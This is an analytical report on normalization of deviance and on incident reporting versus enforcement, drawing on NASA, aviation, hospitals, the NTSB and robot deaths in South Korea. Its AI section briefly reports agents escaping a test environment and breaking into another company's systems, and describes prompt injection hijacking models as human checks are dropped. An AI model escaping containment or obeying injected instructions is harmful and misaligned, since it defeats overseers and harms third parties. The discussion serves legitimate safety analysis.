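Most large organizations have deadlines, long safe periods and managers who rely on summaries, so finding these mechanisms in a company does not show that it is heading for a disaster. They are more useful for explaining why a company might leave a known fault alone.

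### How people react to near misses

The shuttle accidents involved one agency and one unusual machine, but experiments can test whether other people also find near misses reassuring. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a manager whose decisions on a space project led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both quite differently from the manager whose project failed. Luck helps to separate a near miss from a failure, so the participants were partly rewarding the manager for being lucky.

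In a second experiment, participants made decisions about a simulated rover and received estimates of how likely its wheels were to fail. Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley think the near misses made people feel safer without changing their estimate of the odds of failure.

These experiments avoid a weakness of the shuttle research because the researchers decided who learned about a near miss, instead of looking for one after a disaster. But the participants were individuals making choices in which nobody could die, and organizations have engineers and formal reviews that might correct a person's first reaction. The shuttle accidents suggest that such reviews do not always help, since NASA's reviewers repeatedly accepted the faults.

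Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. The study found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Airlines show a similar split. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US commercial airlines. The data covered 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near-miss incidents*. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, as the learning view predicts. They also learned from near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not from those that looked harmless.

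The Enterprise cites research finding that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights. Very few of these errors lead to an accident, and an airline can't reasonably be expected to investigate each one as if it had. Peter Madsen told The Daily Universe that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). If airlines still overlook the near misses that look harmless, industries with weaker reporting probably overlook more.

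These results help reconcile the two views. An organization can learn from accidents and alarming near misses while growing used to milder ones. NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, to fix cracked parts and faulty wiring that could clearly destroy a shuttle, but it kept flying with faults whose danger was ambiguous.

### Evidence from other industries

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries, including 14 on health care. The papers describe anaesthesia staff disconnecting a patient's monitors early to free up the operating room, and train drivers passing so many caution signals that the signals stop meaning much to them. Recurring factors they identified include production pressure, leadership, workplace culture and the absence of bad consequences. Sedlar and colleagues also warn that a new safeguard can encourage shortcuts, because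 people treat it as a solution instead of a backup.

Barkett and colleagues describe the review by Sedlar and colleagues as finding consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector. That is unsurprising, because the review included only papers that discussed normalization of deviance or the closely related normalization of risk. Sedlar and colleagues list 13 of the 33 papers as conceptual, and many of the others are case studies or analyses of past incidents. They did not formally assess the quality of the papers, since standard methods do not suit conceptual work. The review is a useful guide to how researchers think normalization happens, but it does not measure how common normalization is or how often it leads to an accident.

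Writers also use "normalization of deviance" for different things. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, applies it to "flagrant violations of procedure" that become normal even though everyone involved knows better. His example is a 2014 plane crash in which the pilots had ignored checklists. The NASA engineers, by contrast, followed their procedures and thought they were right. A company could address the pilots' behaviour by enforcing its checklists, but stricter enforcement would have done little about the O-rings.

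Some evidence comes from organizations that were operating normally, not from the aftermath of a disaster. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, hospital staff described hesitating to raise problems that everyone around them accepted. One described a new clinician who found the rules for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than at other hospitals, and who noticed that people accept such rules after a while. This account does not show that the rules were unsafe.

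### The charge of hindsight

Researchers usually identify normalization after a disaster, when they already know which warning mattered. In 1985 NASA's engineers did not. Every mission produced many faults, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official danger category as the boosters. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* notes that it is surprisingly hard, both before and after an accident, to tell whether a near miss was a warning or a false alarm. (AIHA is an association for workplace health and safety professionals.)

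Choosing cases because they ended badly creates a further problem. Suppose half of all organizations with dangerous technology tolerate a known fault, and tolerating it has no effect on their risk of disaster. Half of all disasters would still happen at organizations that had tolerated a fault, and investigators would blame the tolerance each time. To find out whether tolerance raises the risk, researchers also need to study organizations that tolerated faults and had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that their three historical cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure.

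Vaughan's 2021 book is about air traffic control, which mostly gets things right. An author's note in Vaughan (2024) describes the book as her "negative case". The comparison is useful, but one success and a few failures cannot show how much normalization raises the risk, and she chose air traffic control because it was a success.

A more practical remedy is to count how often people depart from a rule when nothing goes wrong. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes using electronic medical records to do this. If most staff skip a step every day, an investigator should not treat one nurse who skipped it as unusually careless. A similar count at the Ford plant where Robert Williams died would have helped show whether workers routinely went in with the power on, which is still unclear.

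Relaxing a standard can also be reasonable, since some standards are stricter than necessary, but it depends on the evidence for the change. NASA could have tested how well cold O-rings seal, and a bad result would have given it a reason to stop. It relied largely on flights that had come back safely, which could not show how close the rings had come to failing. The Columbia board found that in both accidents engineers understood what was happening to the shuttle but not why. An organization that relaxes a standard without understanding the cause of a fault is relying on luck, even if its decision is right.

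### Applying the idea to AI developers

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues applied the idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, arguing that all four mechanisms are present. Companies compete to release models first, and governments see AI as a matter of national power. A company may treat good test scores and earlier releases without a disaster as evidence that the next model is safe. Safety researchers work on different teams from the people who decide on releases, so their concerns may not reach those people or change their minds. The companies also write and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

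These are reasons to suspect normalization, but they do not establish it. The paper also cites an OpenAI incident from July 2026, in which AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but showing normalization would require evidence that OpenAI had seen smaller escapes before and accepted them.

In a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as a web page (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies increasingly let a model's output trigger important actions even though models do not follow instructions reliably. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time". Past success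 is especially weak evidence here, because an attacker can wait until the system controls something valuable. Rehberger's argument is easier to check than a general claim about company culture. An auditor could ask when a company removed a human approval step and whether it had new evidence that the model could resist attacks.

Barkett and colleagues concede that some of the evidence is ambiguous, including the departure of safety researchers and the revision of safety policies, because both could also happen at companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose, among other things, comparing the accounts of former employees, several of whom describe standards eroding as releases went by without visible harm. These accounts can reveal what companies do not publish, but people who leave and speak out are likely to be more critical than those who stay.

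The main proposal is to test whether policy changes follow safety information or competitive events. Researchers would collect every public version of each company's safety policy, classify each change as stricter or looser, and compare the dates of the changes with those of the information and events. If companies are learning, they should clarify or tighten their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. If they are normalizing deviance, their policies should become looser and give them more room to adjust to what their rivals do.

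The timing of a policy change alone could be misleading because AI companies release models so often. Suppose that rivals release an important model every three weeks on average, at random times. The chance that at least one came out in the 30 days before any given policy change is 1 − e^(−30/21), or about 76%. Most changes would then closely follow a rival's release even if competition had no influence on them. Researchers would need to show that changes follow releases more often than chance predicts, which is difficult with so few companies and revisions.

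Some changes would also be hard to classify, because a rival's release can provide safety information if it reveals a danger that nobody had seen. The clearest sign of normalization would be a company loosening a rule soon after a rival's release, without new evidence that the rule was unnecessary. To rule out such evidence, researchers would need to see the company's internal test results, which may not be published.

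## The case that reports change little unless someone can compel action

Some researchers think that an organization's response to a hazard depends on who investigates it, who can force a change and who bears the consequences if nothing changes. In their view, people often know about the hazard already, and organizations have no natural tendency either to get safer or to grow used to danger. This explanation differs from normalization of deviance. NASA's managers believed the shuttle was safe to fly, so better evidence might have stopped them from flying it. More evidence will not persuade a factory manager to act if the manager already knows that a robot is dangerous but expects a fence to cost the plant more than an accident would.

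Researchers can test this view by comparing places that face the same hazard under authorities with different powers. A clear warning should work about as well as an inspection if firms lack information, but it should do little if they lack a reason to act.

### Why accidents persist

The theoretical starting point for this case is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow classified technologies by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another too quickly for anyone to stop a fault from spreading. Perrow argued that a system with both, such as a nuclear plant, will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. Extra safety devices may not help, because each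 adds parts that can interact.

In most robot deaths, a worker walks within reach of an arm and the arm moves. These are not what Perrow called system accidents. He thought simple failures of a part or a person were far more common, so a firm that has the same robot accident twice cannot use his theory as an excuse.

His remarks on power are more relevant. He thought shipping had stayed so dangerous partly because most victims were seamen with little influence, whereas air passengers included powerful people and airlines lost business after a crash. Factory maintenance workers have more in common with the seamen than with the air passengers.

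Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's ideas on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to count against Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

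Sagan identified several obstacles to learning from such events. Feedback is ambiguous, since the air force could treat Volk Field as a near disaster or as proof that its safeguards worked. Leaders would rather blame an operator than a design they approved. Operators who expect blame file false reports or none at all, and secrecy keeps one unit from hearing about another's mistakes. A new reporting form would not remove any of these obstacles. American aviation uses both legal protection for people who report, which might make them more honest, and outside investigators, who have less reason to protect the leadership.

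### The high-reliability reply

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe Perrow and Sagan's approach as one of two prominent sociological schools of thought on safety. The other began with Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. These organizations ran complex, tightly coupled technology with remarkably few serious accidents. La Porte's group thought this was because they trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank.

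Karl Weick, a psychologist who developed these ideas further, and Kathleen Sutcliffe retell the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck. Planes in the air diverted to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation. Nobody outside the ship had to force this response. But the report reached someone who could clear the deck at once, and reports from a factory floor or a hospital ward rarely reach someone who can act so immediately.

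La Porte complained that Sagan had turned a description of a few unusual organizations into a theory that good management can prevent every accident. The complaint is fair, and it narrows the dispute, because La Porte also thought that these organizations depended partly on well-informed outsiders watching them. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, argue from the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 that even such organizations can have disasters. Leveson and colleagues find one school too pessimistic and the other too optimistic, and add that reliability differs from safety. For example, a robot that restarts whenever it is told to is reliable, but it can kill someone standing next to it.

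Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied organizational accidents, thought managers could build a safety culture through persistent practical measures. He was less hopeful that accidents would motivate lasting change, and wrote that the conversions they produce "are all too often shortlived". The coal mines whose improvement faded within five years fit that description.

### What inspections and publicity achieve

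Inspections are hard to evaluate because agencies tend to visit workplaces that already look dangerous. Injuries there would probably fall even without an inspection, through regression to the mean, while any lasting danger would make inspections look useless. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can therefore be highly inaccurate.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by inspecting some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, relative to the uninspected ones. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team found no effect on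 jobs or wages, and no reduction in sales or credit ratings.

A 9.4% reduction means about one fewer injury a year at a workplace that would otherwise have ten. Firms might have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, but that would mostly hide minor ones. Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries, which suggests that expensive injuries became rarer too.

This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything in the research on airlines or mines. It shows that a visit from an authority reduces injuries, but not how much of the improvement came from compulsion, because inspectors explain hazards as well as threatening fines. The agency also picked these workplaces at random rather than because somebody had been hurt there, so the study doesn't show whether firms would have responded to an accident without a visit.

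Publicity can reach many more workplaces than inspectors can. In 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about serious violations. It normally did so only if the fine reached a cutoff, which Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* gives as $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but normally only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to estimate how publicity affected other workplaces.

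After an OSHA press release, nearby workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. JLC, a magazine for builders, reports a 73% improvement in compliance at nearby workplaces, though injuries would not necessarily fall by the same percentage.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. People other than the regulator can therefore compel action, provided they have bargaining power and hear the news. An American Economic Association article suggests that weaker unions and struggling newspapers could reduce the effect, though Johnson told the association that social media might also publicize bad practices where local news is scarce. The press releases also announced fines that OSHA had already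 proposed after an inspection. The study therefore supports publicity backed by enforcement, and offers less evidence about a company that publishes an account of its own incident and faces no penalty.

### Hospitals collected reports but investigated few of them

England's National Health Service (NHS) created a national incident reporting system in 2003. According to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, it had collected over 4 million reports at a time when NASA's much older aviation system held about 1.25 million. The article cites long-term studies that found little evidence that care had become safer.

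Later research describes similar problems. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, list missing reports, lack of feedback and too little organizational learning among the problems that remain despite electronic systems. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals in which preventable harm occurred in 7% of stays, and serious or fatal preventable harm in 1%. The paper also credits decades of safety work with progress in areas such as hospital infections. It is hard to say how much reporting contributed to that progress without comparable hospitals that had no reporting system.

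Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, blames the way health care copied incident reporting from aviation. Reformers hoped a report would work like the discovery of a defective orange wire in one aircraft, which leads the whole industry to check its planes. But aviation's reporting grew out of decades of investigating accidents. Health care had no such history, and it copied the easiest part, which was collecting data. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the NHS system, and staff could have counted common incidents like these in some other way.

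Macrae also thinks many hospitals were wrong to treat a rising number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture, because repeated reports of the same event suggest that nobody has fixed the problem. A falling number can also mislead, because staff may have stopped noticing the problem or grown tired of reporting it. Many hospitals also have staff report to their managers, who can filter out bad news or punish the person who reports it. Airlines usually send reports to a separate safety team that answers to the board, and expect managers to account for the improvements they make after an investigation.

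This explanation is plausible, but it is based mainly on a comparison of the two industries. Macrae did not measure what happened when a hospital adopted the airline approach. He had also advised the parliamentary committee that recommended an independent investigator for patient safety in England. Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness he describes, because the people who run them can collect reports but cannot make a company open its records to an investigator.

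Some hospitals do respond to most of their reports, which is evidence against the claim that reports are filed and ignored. *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* (Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,973 reports from two hospitals and found improvement actions documented in 83% of them. But a documented action may never be carried out, as Wikimedia's follow-up records suggest.

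### Two aviation designs

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early because its crew misunderstood an instruction. It hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

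The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by paying for a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because it recognized that people would not trust a regulator that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. (AOPA is an association of aircraft owners and pilots.)

People who report also get some legal protection, under conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was accidental, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, so in practice the system is mainly for near misses and hazards, while accidents go to the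 NTSB.

| Stage | NASA's reporting system | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or other aviation worker chooses to report | The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States |
| Examination | Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it | Investigators gather evidence and determine the probable cause |
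| Identity | Staff remove names and destroy the original report | Investigators put their factual reports in a public file |
| Result | Selected reports enter a public database; urgent hazards lead to an alert | A public report, sometimes with recommendations to named organizations |
| Power to order a change | None | None |
| Follow-up | The organization that receives an alert decides what to do | The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it closes it, usually after several years |

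By April 2026, NASA's system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to simple fixes. After one about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport in 2023, an airport representative promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, a different airport concluded that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions and worked with its controllers to prevent a repeat.

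NASA also says the system contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. Reports helped identify the problem, but the FAA made the remedy mandatory. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Aviation reporting is not much better documented than hospital reporting in this respect, even though Macrae holds aviation up as the model.

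### How many NTSB recommendations organizations adopt

Organizations act on most NTSB recommendations even though the NTSB cannot compel them to, which suggests that reports can achieve something without compulsion. Counting each recipient separately, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 closed in 2025 after acceptable action and nine after unacceptable action, so about 88% of those decisions were favourable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives rates between 80% and 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) cites an earlier finding that recipients carried out over 80% of recommendations from 1967 to 1995.

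The 88% excludes recommendations that are still open. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 1,143 open recommendations as of 30 September 2025 and 79 acceptable closures in the preceding 12 months. At that pace, the backlog would take about 14 years to clear even if the NTSB issued no new recommendations, and it issued 138 in those 12 months.

Recipients also differ in how often they act on recommendations. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. The federal railroad regulator has done much worse, acting on only five of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

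Cost probably explains part of the variation. In 2022, a seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing ten people, after part of its tail controls came apart because a small lock ring was missing. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring after each repair. This change placed little burden on anyone, and the NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2026. By contrast, the NTSB has asked the FAA since 2016 to require flight data recorders on all charter and air-taxi flights, and has repeated the request five times. Featherston and colleagues found that at least 19 people had died in later accidents that led the NTSB to raise the issue again.

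In the FAA's defence, its former head Randy Babbitt told Featherston and colleagues that the agency must weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would help. Some recommendations may cost more than they are worth, so refusing one does not always show a failure to learn. The NTSB's overall success still counts against the strongest version of the third view. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, but it names who should act, judges their answers in public and keeps asking. A hospital database lacks this kind of pressure, which seems to work best when the change is cheap. The NTSB uses the same procedure for driver-assistance systems.

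### A regulator that nobody compelled

The FAA has the powers the NTSB lacks, but it left a known hazard in place near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. In 2013, according to the Washington Examiner, a helicopter and an airliner almost collided there. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes an incident in which they came within 200 feet of each other. A working group then recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter on that route collided with an airliner, killing 67 people.

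The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and had not acted in time. Local air traffic controllers had also raised concerns. The FAA closed the relevant part of the route only after the crash, when the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation. An organization can have the reports, the analysis and the legal authority to act, and still do nothing for over a decade. The case does not show whether FAA managers had come to see the close encounters as normal or had no pressing reason to act, and both may be true.

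The investigation ended in January 2026 with 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Six months later, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) said that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution. One recommendation concerned equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB had favoured this equipment since 2008, and it estimated that the equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

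The victims' families lobbied Congress to make the equipment mandatory. On 7 December 2026, leading lawmakers announced a compromise bill that would require it on military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

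## South Korea: have repeated robot deaths changed how robots are maintained?

South Korea had 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2021, the highest density in the world, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported by SunStar. Its safety rules already required employers to fence robots off and lock them out during repairs, and since 2022 a chief executive can go to prison over a worker's death. South Korea is therefore a good place to examine whether repeated accidents, binding rules and the threat of punishment can change how factories maintain robots.

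### The Goseong death and its headline

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a man in his forties was checking a robot's sensor at a plant in Goseong, a southern county. The plant packs bell peppers for export, and the robot lifted boxes onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs robots, not for the plant. The robot gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

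Asia Economy's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the sensor had mistaken the man for a box. A police official later rejected this in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death...* (2023), saying that the machine was not sophisticated enough to confuse a person with anything. Security footage indicated that the man had walked up to the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it. SunStar reported that police thought human error was a more likely cause than a problem with the machine.

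The AI Incident Database still carries the first version of the story. Its summary in *インシデント 599* describes a robot that reportedly could not tell the man from a box, and lists him as an employee of the packing plant. A factory manager who relied on that entry might buy a better sensor and not think about the visiting technicians who work on the plant's robots.

"Human error" is not a much more useful explanation, because a person testing a box sensor can be expected to carry a box. Neither explains why the arm could move at full force while someone stood within its reach. The robot may have needed power for the test, which would have ruled out a lockout. The usual protection for such work is to limit the robot to slow movements and give the technician a switch that stops it when released, but the press accounts mention neither measure.

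### The accidents before and after

CBS News and Asia Economy list four other accidents from 2022 and 2023. The workplace-safety blog safetycare describes another from 2025. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) reports a second death in Goseong, at a different company's factory.

| Date and place | What the worker was doing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Pyeongtaek, milk factory | Not reported | A robot near a conveyor belt crushed the worker to death |
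| March 2023, Gunsan, car-parts factory | Examining the robot | The robot crushed and seriously injured the worker |
| May 2023, Anseong, car-parts factory | Not reported | A welding robot trapped the worker against a device that holds parts in place |
| June 2023, Jangseong, factory | Cleaning robot equipment | A colleague started the machine by accident, and its arm killed the worker |
| November 2023, Goseong, vegetable plant | Checking a sensor | The robot gripped the worker and pressed him against a conveyor belt |
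| January 2025, Cheonan, plating plant | Checking the inside of a container | The robot trapped the worker against the container; he died three days later |
| September 2026, Goseong, food factory | Checking a fault | A colleague reset the robot, thinking the worker had left; he died four days later |

In all five cases where the task is known, the worker was inspecting, checking or cleaning rather than doing routine production work. The Jangseong death and the second Goseong death were especially similar, because in both a colleague started the machine while somebody was still within its reach. If each person who enters puts a personal lock on the power switch and keeps the key, a colleague who miscounts the people inside cannot restart the robot.

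Journalists tend to pick earlier cases that resemble the latest one, so the table cannot show how common this pattern is. A November 2023 report by the Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency (KOSHA) gives a better indication. It covers ten robot deaths between January 2020 and August 2023. All ten workers were crushed. Six of them were repairing, inspecting or preparing a robot, and five of those six had not stopped the robot first.

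The problem extends beyond robots. KOSHA's research institute analysed 272 reports on factory workers who died between 2016 and 2019 after machinery trapped them. About 54% of the accidents happened during non-routine work such as repair, maintenance and cleaning, according to Moon's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures*. The deadliest machines were conveyor belts, overhead cranes and forklifts. The employer should have installed a guard in 132 of the cases, but in 115 of those there was none. Only four of the deaths happened with a guard in place.

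These figures come only from fatal accidents, so they do not measure how much a guard lowers the risk. But they make it hard to argue that Korean factories tried the standard remedy and it failed.

### Are the workers to blame?

Lee, Shin and Lim focus more on the workers. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, they sorted 369 Korean robot accidents from 2009 to 2019 by task and cause. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but often during irregular jobs, such as removing debris without properly stopping the machine.

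The researchers classified the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents as unsafe behaviour and of the other 132 as unsafe conditions. The most common unsafe behaviour, with 148 cases, was entering a dangerous place or touching a dangerous part. Among the root causes, they found inadequate physical capability in 335 accidents and mental stress in 219. They concluded that companies' risk assessments should cover workers' psychology, traits and abilities, as well as how work is organized.

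Much of this argument depends on how accidents are classified. "Access to dangerous places" describes equally well a worker who walks up to a moving robot and a plant where a person can reach a moving robot without anything cutting the power. An investigator could therefore record the same accident as an unsafe behaviour or an unsafe condition.

The root-cause findings have a different weakness, which is that Lee, Shin and Lim had no comparison group of workers without accidents. Without one, the figure of 91% for accidents involving workers with an inadequate physical capability doesn't show whether that inadequacy is more common among workers who have accidents. They also did not analyse the workers' age, experience or type of employment, which could have shown whether some people were at greater risk.

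Their own case studies of three risk assessments at large electronics manufacturers suggest that the companies had not finished dealing with physical hazards. In two of the three workplaces, no barrier separated the worker from the robot, although they came within two metres of each other. One company identified 27 hazards and judged that 20 needed immediate action, such as providing proper protective equipment, though a helmet and goggles offer little protection against being crushed by a robot arm.

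The paper is stronger where it explains why people behave unsafely. It mentions heavy workloads, tight deadlines, staff shortages, missing procedures and missing safety devices, most of which the employer controls. A company acting on this list would change its schedules and machines before testing its workers' personalities.

In Asia Economy's *Main Cause of Fatal Crushing Accidents in Industrial Sites*, an official at KOSHA's research institute said workers often remove guards because they find them inconvenient. If supervisors see this every day and come to accept it, it is normalization of deviance, but the official's remark does not show how often supervisors do. A guard that many workers remove may be badly designed for the repairs they have to do.

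### Deaths per year and deaths per robot

Asia Economy cites official statistics that record 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. Set against KOSHA's ten later deaths, they give these annual averages:

2011–2020: 29 deaths / 10 years = 2.9 a year

January 2020–August 2023: 10 deaths / 3.67 years = 2.7 a year

The two numbers are almost the same, but ten deaths are too few to establish that the risk was stable. If deaths occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 1.3 to 5.0 deaths a year, so the risk could have halved since the 2010s or risen by 70%.

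Both periods also include 2020, so some deaths count twice. Removing the overlap could change the direction of the trend. If one of the ten deaths happened in 2020, the average rose slightly, from 3.1 a year in 2011–2019 to 3.4 a year from 2021 on. If five did, the average fell by almost a third, from 2.7 to 1.9. The comparison also assumes that the official statistics and KOSHA's report count robot deaths the same way.

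Even a flat number of deaths can mean less danger per robot. As an illustration, suppose that South Korea had an average of 230,000 industrial robots at work in the first period and 365,000 in the second. (These are round numbers chosen for the example, not official counts.) Then

2.9 / 230,000 = 12.6 deaths per million robots a year

2.7 / 365,000 = 7.4 deaths per million robots a year

On these assumptions, the death rate per robot fell by about 40% while the annual number of deaths hardly changed. But the range of 1.3 to 5.0 deaths a year becomes 3.6 to 13.7 per million robots, and the upper end is higher than the earlier rate. Even with this much growth in the number of robots, ten deaths are too few to rule out that robots stayed just as dangerous.

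A lower rate would also not show whether repairs had become safer, because newer robots may need fewer repairs or do light work in which a collision is survivable. The pattern of accidents is therefore more informative here than the rate. If plants had learned to stop robots before repairing them, deaths next to a running robot should have become a smaller share of the total. In KOSHA's ten cases, such deaths still made up half of the total and all but one of the deaths during repair, inspection or preparation.

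### Rules and inspections before Goseong

The fence and lockout rules were in force before any of the accidents in the table. A fence keeps out passers-by, but technicians have to go inside it to do maintenance, so the lockout matters more for them. The lockout depends on people doing it every time, even when the fault seems trivial and production is held up.

In July 2023, four months before the first Goseong death, official guidance allowed safeguards other than fences for collaborative robots, which manufacturers design to work beside people. This was not necessarily a weaker standard or a sign that the regulator had grown comfortable with the hazard, because a robot that limits its own force, or stops when a person comes near, can be safe without a fence. The guidance also has no obvious connection with the Goseong death, since police described the machine involved as a simple one for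 putting boxes on pallets.

The government was also asking companies to take more responsibility for finding their own hazards. *제조업 중업종 사업장의 유해위험요인과 산업재해의 연관성 분석* (박, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Ulsan, describes a November 2022 government plan to build accident prevention around companies' risk assessments. The thesis notes that South Korea's rate of fatal work accidents was still above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The plan relies on companies doing the assessments well. The assessments that Lee, Shin and Lim examined came from businesses with more than 1,000 workers, and smaller factories probably have fewer people who know how to assess risks.

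Inspections seem to help, but the Korean evidence overstates the effect. Moon reports that the accident rate at workplaces fell to a fifth of its earlier level after the labour ministry supervised them. Regression to the mean probably explains much of that fall, since randomized inspections in California reduced injuries by only 9.4%.

### The threat of prison

The Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022, punishes business owners, senior managers and companies when their failure to meet safety duties leads to a serious accident. Earlier safety law could also punish companies, but the Act targets the people who decide how much to spend on safety. If factories neglect lockout because their leaders have no reason to care about it, the Act should reduce that neglect.

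Courts have used it, with very different results. None of the following cases involved a robot.

- In April 2023 the Masan branch of the Changwon District Court sentenced the chief executive of a steel company to a year in prison and fined the company 100 million won, then about $75,000 (창원지방법원 마산지원's *2022고합95* (2023)).
- The same month, in 의정부지방법원 고양지원's *2022고단3254* (2023), a court in Goyang fined a company 30 million won. It gave the individual charged under the Act an 18-month sentence but suspended it for three years.
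- In October 2024 a court in Yeongdeok acquitted a small construction company and its head of the charge under the Act. It fined the company 10 million won under the ordinary safety law and gave the site manager a suspended sentence (대구지방법원 영덕지원's *2023고단226* (2024)).

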